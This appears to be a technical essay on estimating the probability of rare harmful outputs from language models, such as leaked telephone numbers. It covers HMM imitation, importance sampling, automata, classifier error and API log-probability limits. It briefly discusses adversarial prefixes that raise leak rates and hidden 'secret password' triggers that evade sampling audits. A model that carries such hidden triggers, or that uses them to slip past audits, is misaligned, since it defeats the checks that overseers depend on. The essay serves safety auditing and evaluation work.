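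The toxicity results also suggest that steering needs only a rough imitation of the large model. GPT-2 Large had an average maximum toxicity of 0.385 on a standard set of prompts. Steering with an ordinary HMM reduced it to 0.163. LTLA predicts continuations much better than the HMM, but reduced toxicity only slightly further, to 0.152.

### How wrong the answer can be

The KL divergence limits the error for any pattern. Let p be the pattern's probability under the language model and q its probability under the imitation. If we divide all outputs into those that match and those that don't, the divergence between these two-way distributions is

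d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Grouping outputs can only lower the divergence, so d(p, q) ≤ D. To turn this into a limit on the error, consider d(p, q) − 2(p − q)² as q varies. Its derivative is

(q − p) × (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4).

The second factor is never negative, because q(1 − q) is at most ¼. The expression therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, and its minimum, at q = p, is zero. So 2(p − q)² ≤ d(p, q) ≤ D, and

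|p − q| ≤ √(D/2).

This is Pinsker's inequality. A divergence of 0.02 nats over the whole output allows an error of up to 0.1. If the divergence is 0.02 nats *per token*, it adds up to 1 nat over 50 tokens, which allows an error of about 0.7.

For a rare pattern, d(p, q) ≤ D gives a tighter limit. The table shows which true probabilities are compatible with the imitation's answer.

| Imitation's answer | True probability if D = 0.02 | True probability if D = 1 |
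|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.046 to 0.165 | 0 to 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 0 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0 to 0.0029 | 0 to 0.095 |

The extremes can occur if the two models differ only in how often the pattern appears. Even with a total divergence of 0.02, an answer of one in a million from the simpler model could therefore be almost 3,000 times too low. An auditor could use the simpler model to show that a pattern is uncommon, but not to tell a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

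The perplexities from the LTLA experiments indicate how far real HMMs are from this level of accuracy. A 60% drop in next-token perplexity means that the average loss fell by ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92 nats. The loss can't fall below the language model's own entropy, so the standard HMM's divergence must have been at least 0.92 nats for the next token alone. At that divergence, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on the average error of at least 0.68. The actual error for a particular pattern may be much smaller than this bound.

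Training also does little to correct the HMM's errors on rare patterns. If a private number has probability 0.000001 and the HMM makes it a thousand times less likely, this adds only about 0.000006 nats to the divergence. About five in five million training samples would contain the number.

The auditor could also search the training samples directly. For a pattern with probability 0.00002, five million samples give a relative standard error of 10%, without the error that comes from imitating the large model. The HMM can estimate the probability for a new prompt without new samples, but this is of limited use if the prompt hardly affects its estimates.

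### What researchers have measured

Direct measurements of a simpler model's error against the language model are hard to find. For NFA-LM, the researchers compared their estimates with exact HMM values for 232 patterns, and the largest relative error was 0.3%. This shows that the algorithm works, but the reference values came from an HMM with only 128 hidden states. By the limit Yidou-Weng and colleagues proved, such an HMM can carry at most 7 bits of information from the text so far to the rest of the output, so its probabilities could be far from those of Gemma-4-E2B, the language model it imitated.

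An auditor could easily test the HMM on common patterns by choosing a hundred with probabilities around 0.01, estimating each probability from 9,900 of the language model's responses, and comparing the estimates with the HMM's answers. The same responses could be used for every pattern if the prompt is the same. Good agreement would be little evidence that the HMM is accurate for patterns with a probability of one in a million, because a sample of that size would almost always miss them.

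### Using the imitation to guide a sampler

We can also use the HMM to propose outputs and the language model to correct their probabilities. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial outputs in parallel. After each token, the method weights the partial outputs to correct for the difference between the sampler and the language model, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. On function calls, keyword sentences and database queries, sampling with the HMM's guidance approached the correct distribution with far fewer partial outputs than sampling that only rules out forbidden tokens.

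Dang and colleagues wanted to generate text, but an auditor could use the same kind of correction to estimate a pattern probability. Suppose a model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and then writes the private number with probability 0.02 after A and 0.10 after B, so the true pattern probability is 0.06. The HMM's estimates of the last two probabilities are 0.03 and 0.05, which give a pattern probability of 0.04.

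A sampler guided by the HMM starts with A with probability 0.5 × 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.375 and with B with probability 0.625, and then always writes the number. The correcting weights are

for A: 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.375 ≈ 0.027,

for B: 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.625 = 0.08.

The average weight is 0.375 × 0.027 + 0.625 × 0.08 = 0.06, which is correct even though the HMM was wrong. If the HMM imitated the language model perfectly, every weight would equal the pattern probability, and one sample would be enough. The guidance also helps with the earlier problem of a long telephone number that can start anywhere, because the HMM can steer the text towards a suitable place for the number.

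The result is a statistical estimate of the language model's probability, which is usually more useful to an auditor than an exact value for the HMM that imitates it. But as with any importance sampling, a finite sample may miss most of that probability if the HMM assigns far too little probability to one way of producing the number.

### Automata learned by asking questions

An HMM is fitted to random samples, but a learning algorithm can also choose which texts to query the language model with. *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to build a probabilistic deterministic automaton, in which each state has its own next-symbol distribution. The exact recursion applies directly to this automaton.

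Their algorithm queries the model for its next-symbol distribution after various strings. If two strings lead to equivalent distributions, both immediately and after each continuation tried so far, the algorithm assigns them to the same state of the automaton. It then searches for a string on which the automaton and the model differ, and adds a state if it finds one. For a large language model, this search can only try random strings, so it may miss a difference.

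Carrasco and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 with the sentences from the earlier ReLM audit, in which a man or a woman "was trained in" one of ten fields. They used a second automaton to restrict GPT-2 to these sentences and kept only the two most likely symbols at each step. The results varied considerably with a tokeniser setting that controls whether a word starts with a space. Without the space, "medicine" is split into three tokens ("med", "ic" and "ine") instead of being a single token. An auditor could have scored all 20 sentences individually with the chain rule, so the learned automaton is more useful for larger sets of outputs.

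For rare patterns, the main difficulty is deciding when two distributions are equivalent. In one of the paper's speed tests on artificial automata, probabilities were divided into 100 intervals, and two distributions counted as equivalent if they gave each symbol a probability in the same interval. If the intervals are equally wide, 0.0001 and 0.009 fall into the same one, so the learned automaton could be wrong by a factor of 90 at a single step. Finer intervals reduce this error but create more states. For unrestricted text from a transformer, almost every prefix could get its own state.

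### The matrix calculation in text diffusion models

Some diffusion models already produce a simple distribution when they run, so they don't need a separate model to imitate them. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* uses PLAID, a diffusion model that starts with random numbers for a whole text and gradually removes the noise. At every step, it predicts a distribution over tokens for each position in the finished text, treating the positions as independent.

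An automaton can then read the positions one after another. For each position k, let Mₖ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the total probability of the tokens that take the automaton from state i to state j. If the automaton starts in state 1, the probability that the text matches is

(1, 0, …, 0) × M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₗ × v,

where l is the number of positions and v marks the accepting states as before. Suppose the pattern is c(a|u)t and the model gives "c" probability 0.7 in the first position, "a" 0.3 and "u" 0.5 in the second, and "t" 0.5 in the third. The product is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.28.

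The paper's tool, DIFFINITY, uses the gradient of this probability to push each denoising step towards a match. It produced matching text 92.9% of the time on average for patterns in ordinary language and 68.4% for JSON, a structured data format. Unlike Ctrl-G, it doesn't guarantee a match, because the gradient only makes one more likely. The calculation also slows the model down. For an automaton with 71,735 transitions, generating 64 tokens took 73.6 seconds instead of 33.3.

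The result is exact for one step's distribution, but it isn't the probability that the diffusion model's final output matches the pattern. Suppose the model's final output is either 12 or 34, with equal probability. At an early step, it may give 1 and 3 equal probability in the first position, and 2 and 4 equal probability in the second. The matrix product then gives 34 a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and also gives 0.25 each to 14 and 32, which the model never outputs. As the noise disappears, the model settles on one of the two numbers, and the calculated probability of 34 moves towards 0 or 1.

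PLAID ends by picking the most likely token at each position, so each run either matches the pattern or doesn't, and an auditor has to estimate the pattern's probability by counting matches over many runs. If a diffusion model instead drew its final tokens from the last step's distributions, the auditor could average the matrix product over the runs. This would give an unbiased estimate, usually with less variance than counting.

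## What does a pattern probability leave unknown about a model's behaviour?

A private telephone number is easy to audit for because writing it is itself the harm, but most harmful output has no fixed wording. A model can explain how to build a weapon without using any phrase on an auditor's list, or repeat half the list while refusing to help. In such cases, even an exact pattern probability doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce harmful output.

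### Phrases and meaning

Researchers have compared phrase lists with human judgement, mostly using lists of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 responses from 32 models. Two people labelled 94 of the responses as refusals. The list matched 57 responses, including 53 of the refusals, and missed the other 41, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. Counting matches would therefore give a refusal rate of 28.5% instead of 47%. Calculating the exact probability of the 31 phrases would remove the sampling error but not the error from using the list to identify refusals.

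Phrase lists can also count a compliant response as a refusal. According to *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a response can contain a refusal phrase and still comply, for example by apologising first. How often phrase matching is wrong depends on the responses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it agreed with human labels on 90.0% of answers to XSTest, a set of 450 test prompts, while WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 96.3%.

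An auditor can replace the phrase list with a classifier. For toxic language, Wadhwa and colleagues count a response as a violation if the classifier Detoxify gives it a toxicity probability above 0.5. Detoxify always gives the same text the same score, so BEAVER's bounds are sound, but they apply to the probability that Detoxify scores a response above 0.5, which may differ from the probability that the response is toxic.

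Classifiers differ in how well they match human judgement. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 responses to harmful requests and agreed with each other on 93.4%. Three language models used as judges agreed with the experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of responses, depending on the judge and the expert. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared four judges with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values ranged from 0.74 to 0.94.

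A language model is not always a better judge than a phrase list. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) scored judges by F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the harmful answers and raises few false alarms. Plain language-model judges scored between 0.07 and 0.58 on one set of human-labelled responses. On another set, checking only how the response began scored 0.74.

Even a good classifier can distort a small probability. Let π be the true probability of a harmful response, s the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The probability of a flagged response is

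m = s × π + f × (1 − π).

The table shows m for a classifier with s = 0.95 and f = 0.02.

| True probability of harm | Probability of a flagged response |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.299 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 |
| 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 0 | 0.020 |

False alarms make up about two thirds of the calculated probability m when the true probability π is 0.01, and about 95% when it is 0.001. The auditor can solve the equation for π, which gives (m − f)/(s − f), where f is the false-alarm rate and s is the share of real cases the classifier flags, but this requires a very accurate value of f. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.001, people would have to label about 3,000 harmless responses and find that the classifier had flagged none of them. The false-alarm rate may also change from one prompt to another.

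An auditor can also read a random sample of the matching responses. If the pattern probability is 0.02 and a quarter of the sampled matches are harmful, the probability of a harmful match is about 0.005. This correction works for any pattern, but it doesn't reveal harmful responses that the pattern misses. To find those, the auditor has to read responses that don't match, which again requires a very large sample if the harmful ones are rare.

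A pattern can miss leaked personal data. BEAVER's email test counts only addresses from a known list as leaks, so any other address passes, even if it belongs to a real person. A pattern for digits misses a telephone number written out in words. The auditor can add such variants to the regular expression, but only after thinking of them.

### From one prompt to many

A pattern probability applies to a single prompt x, so a claim about users in general needs an average over the prompts they send:

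P(pattern) = Σ D(x) × P(pattern | x), summed over all prompts x,

where D(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x. Suppose one request in 10,000 mentions a certain street and gets the private number with probability 0.9, while all other requests never get it. The average is 0.00009, or 90 disclosures per million requests. An auditor who calculated the exact probability for 50 random requests would have a 99.5% chance of getting zero every time.

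Wadhwa and colleagues tested a way to extend BEAVER's results to many prompts. They took one prompt from the email task and put each of 50 randomly drawn adversarial texts in front of it. BEAVER certified a combination as risky if the probability of a leak certainly exceeded 10%. For Llama 3.2 3B, it certified 29 of the 50.

This sample still gives only an estimate of the share of all such texts that BEAVER would certify. Wadhwa and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives a 95% interval of 0.432 to 0.718. There would be a 2.5% chance of 29 or more certified texts in a sample of 50 if the true share were 0.432, and the same chance of 29 or fewer if it were 0.718. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER certified 21 of the 50, which gives an interval of 0.282 to 0.568.

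The lower limit is more informative than the upper one. BEAVER certifies a text only if the risk is certain, so the share of risky texts is at least as large as the share it certifies. But the upper limit of 0.718 doesn't apply to the share of risky texts, because some of the 21 uncertified texts may also be risky. The lower limit also means that the average probability of a leak is at least 0.432 × 0.1, or about 0.043.

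The result depends on which prompts the auditor samples. On the 100 email prompts of the main experiment, BEAVER certified 9% for Llama 3.2 3B and 63% for Qwen3-4B. With the adversarial texts, the shares were 58% for Llama and 42% for Qwen. The difference on the adversarial texts could be due to chance, and in the main experiment BEAVER ran out of budget before it could decide many of Llama's prompts. Still, nothing in the main experiment suggests that Llama is so exposed.

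Sampling more texts would narrow the interval. A margin of about five percentage points requires around 384 texts, which would take about an hour at BEAVER's average speed of 9.4 seconds per email prompt. But sampling more texts is a poor way to find rare triggers. If BEAVER certified none of 50 sampled texts, it could still certify up to 5.8% of all the texts.

### Estimating the probability of a rare input

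Low-probability estimation deals directly with rare triggers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how likely a random input is to make a model write a particular token. The models they studied always write the most likely next token, so the output for a given input is fixed and all the randomness comes from the input.

The experiments tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, all with tokens independent of one another. Running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs gave the reference probabilities, and the target tokens were chosen to have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so the target token would usually not appear at all in plain sampling.

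Two of the methods use importance sampling. One uses gradients to find which tokens at each position make the target more likely and draws them more often. It treats the positions as independent, so it can miss a trigger that requires two particular tokens together. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. Both then weight the results to correct for the altered sampling.

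The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then estimates how often the target would score highest. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal activations just before it computes the scores. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹. The estimate can be wrong if the two parts are uncorrelated but still depend on each other.

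Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and extrapolation also did better than plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour. If a model misbehaved only after a secret password and the search never found that password, the estimate would probably be zero.

### Scoring the estimates

Which method is best depends on how one scores the errors. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, Wu and Hilton's score is

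q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

Lower scores are better. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.40, one ten times too low scores 6.70, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. To avoid infinite scores, each method's estimates were adjusted with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that stays finite at zero:

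q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the score finite, and α sets the relative penalty for underestimates and overestimates. The table shows the scores for tenfold errors when ε is negligible.

| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Wu and Hilton's score) | 1.40 | 6.70 |

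They also developed a new method, GA-AMLS, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of activations and measures how far the target token's score is below the highest score in each. It sets a threshold to discard the activations that are furthest behind, then copies the rest and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold. It raises the threshold and repeats the process until the target has the highest score. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survived each round. If a tenth survive each time, nine rounds reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

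With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS did better than the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, which that score penalizes less. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. An auditor might therefore prefer QLD when looking for catastrophic failures and GA-AMLS when there is little time to check false alarms.

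GA-AMLS calculates the probability under a distribution fitted to the model's activations, and some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu therefore present it as a diagnostic tool, not a safety certificate. They tested it only on single-token outputs from Wu and Hilton's small models, so nobody knows yet whether it works on models of current size. The reference values for the rarest tokens are also uncertain, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about four hits in 4.3 billion inputs, a relative standard error of about 48%.

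### Who can see the probabilities

BEAVER requires the full next-token distribution, which anyone can get from a model with published weights. Companies that sell access to closed models through an API return at most a short list of the most likely tokens and the logarithms of their probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models released up to March 2026.

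| Model | Maximum number of tokens listed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 5, in some configurations |
| o1, GPT-5 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| All Claude models | None |

When a user asked about missing log-probabilities in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash (J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply on Google's developer forum was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK 相容性* lists the log-probabilities field as always empty.

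OpenAI's support for log-probabilities has been less predictable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum, users reported that they could get log-probabilities for the tokens GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had written, but got an error when they requested two or more alternatives. One user later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20 alternatives.

Other providers are more open. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek documents a limit of 20 tokens for log-probabilities, although it may restrict them for reasoning models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers. Only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens.

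A short list of the most likely tokens can be enough when the answers to a question are likely. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) used the probability that a model answers "yes" to assess its judgements, and limiting the list to 20 tokens made almost no difference. But a private telephone number will rarely be among the 20 most likely continuations.

The list still limits the probability that a response *begins* with the number. If the number's first token is missing and the last token on the list has a probability of 0.0003, the missing token's probability is at most 0.0003. Multiplying by the probabilities of later tokens can't raise the product, so the same upper limit applies to the whole number. For the lower limit, the auditor can count missing tokens as having zero probability, as *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) does. Both limits require the API to report the original probabilities, without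 rescaling the listed ones to add up to one.

Searching for the number anywhere in the response is much harder. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that some closed APIs return log-probabilities only for text the model wrote, not for text the auditor supplies. Even if the auditor could choose each prefix, the probability missing from the API's list of tokens would add up quickly. If the list covers 95% of the probability at each step, it is guaranteed to cover only about 60% after ten tokens.

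Without log-probabilities, the auditor can count matches in sampled responses. If the model is open, the auditor can instead calculate the probability on a local copy and check that the provider is serving the same model. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) describes a test that compares the API's replies with those of the local copy and learns which prompts best reveal a difference. In one scenario, the API used a "sharpened" version of the model, which gave the model's most common colour in 44% of replies instead of 23%. A version of the test designed to detect one particular substitute model never detected this change.

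Chauvin and colleagues check hosted models for changes by sending the single letter "x" every hour and tracking the log-probabilities of the reply's first token. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, 34 of them in models with published weights. A probability calculated from the published weights may therefore not apply to the version a company hosts.

### Settings, filters and rounding

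Even a developer with full access usually calculates the probability for the model alone, while users deal with a system that adds instructions, decoding settings and filters. The instructions are part of the prompt, so changing them changes every pattern probability. Chauvin and colleagues note that the version of Grok on X ran with altered instructions three times in 2025.

BEAVER's results on mathematics problems show that a pattern's probability can depend on the decoding settings. For Qwen3-30B, the average probability of a correct answer was between 0.392 and 0.394 at a temperature of 0.33, and between 0.404 and 0.426 at a temperature of 1. These intervals don't overlap, so the true average must differ between the two temperatures.

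A filter can make the calculated probability irrelevant to what users see. If a company blocks every response that matches a regular expression for telephone numbers, users never see a match, however likely the model is to produce one. They may still see telephone numbers in forms that the expression misses, and an audit with the same expression would miss those too.

The model's probabilities can also vary between identical requests. Computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. The order can change with the type of processor or with the other requests the server is handling. Chauvin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the same one-letter prompt fluctuated around an average over two weeks.

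A model's output can vary a lot even under greedy decoding, which should always give the same text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models in 12 configurations that varied the type and number of processors and the number of simultaneous requests, and found that the outputs differed between configurations. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at a temperature of zero.

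Sampling is less sensitive to rounding than greedy decoding. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999 and rounding swaps them, a pattern probability can change from 0 to 1 under greedy decoding, but by at most 0.0002 under ordinary sampling. Small errors can still add up over a long text. If rounding raises the log-probability of each of 50 tokens by 0.01, the probability of the whole text is multiplied by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

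An auditor can largely avoid this variation by using 32-bit numbers, which reduced it to nearly zero in the 12-configuration experiment. But if the company runs its model with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, the auditor's result applies to a slightly different system.

### Answers of thousands of tokens

BEAVER's tests covered outputs of 16 to 48 tokens, long enough for an email address or a line of code. Chatbots often write thousands of tokens, especially if they reason before answering, and BEAVER's budget of 100 forward passes is too small to generate even one such response in full.

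The guarantees also weaken as outputs get longer. A search that keeps 99.9% of the probability at each step is guaranteed to keep 97% of the total after 32 tokens, but only 0.7% after 5,000. To guarantee 90% after 5,000 tokens, it would have to keep about 99.998% at each step.

A lower bound computed for a short response also holds for a longer one, because the probability that the private number has appeared can't fall as the response grows. The upper bound may not hold, because that probability can rise. The auditor can't extrapolate from the first 32 tokens either, because the risk per token could be higher or lower after that.

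If a model reasons before it answers, even the lower bound may not apply to what users see, because the first 32 tokens belong to the reasoning, which the company may hide. The probability of a leak in the visible answer is an average over all the reasoning that could come before it, and there are too many possibilities to enumerate.

The auditor can estimate this average by sampling some reasoning texts and calculating the probability of the pattern after each one. Suppose four samples give probabilities of 0.001, 0.0004, 0.03 and 0.0006 that the answer begins with the number. The estimate is their average, 0.008. Four complete responses would probably contain no match. Estimates made this way are correct on average and never have a higher variance than estimates from counting matches in the same number of responses. The estimate in this example still depends heavily on the 0.03 sample,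 so an auditor would need many more than four samples.

Conversations and tools add randomness from outside the model. A user's second message depends on the model's first answer, and a chatbot that searches the web may copy a telephone number from a page that changes the next day. The model's probabilities don't determine the user's message or the search results, so the auditor has to model or sample both. Wadhwa and colleagues note that existing guarantees for multi-turn conversations and for how AI agents choose tools are statistical; they rely on sampling or on adding random noise to the input.
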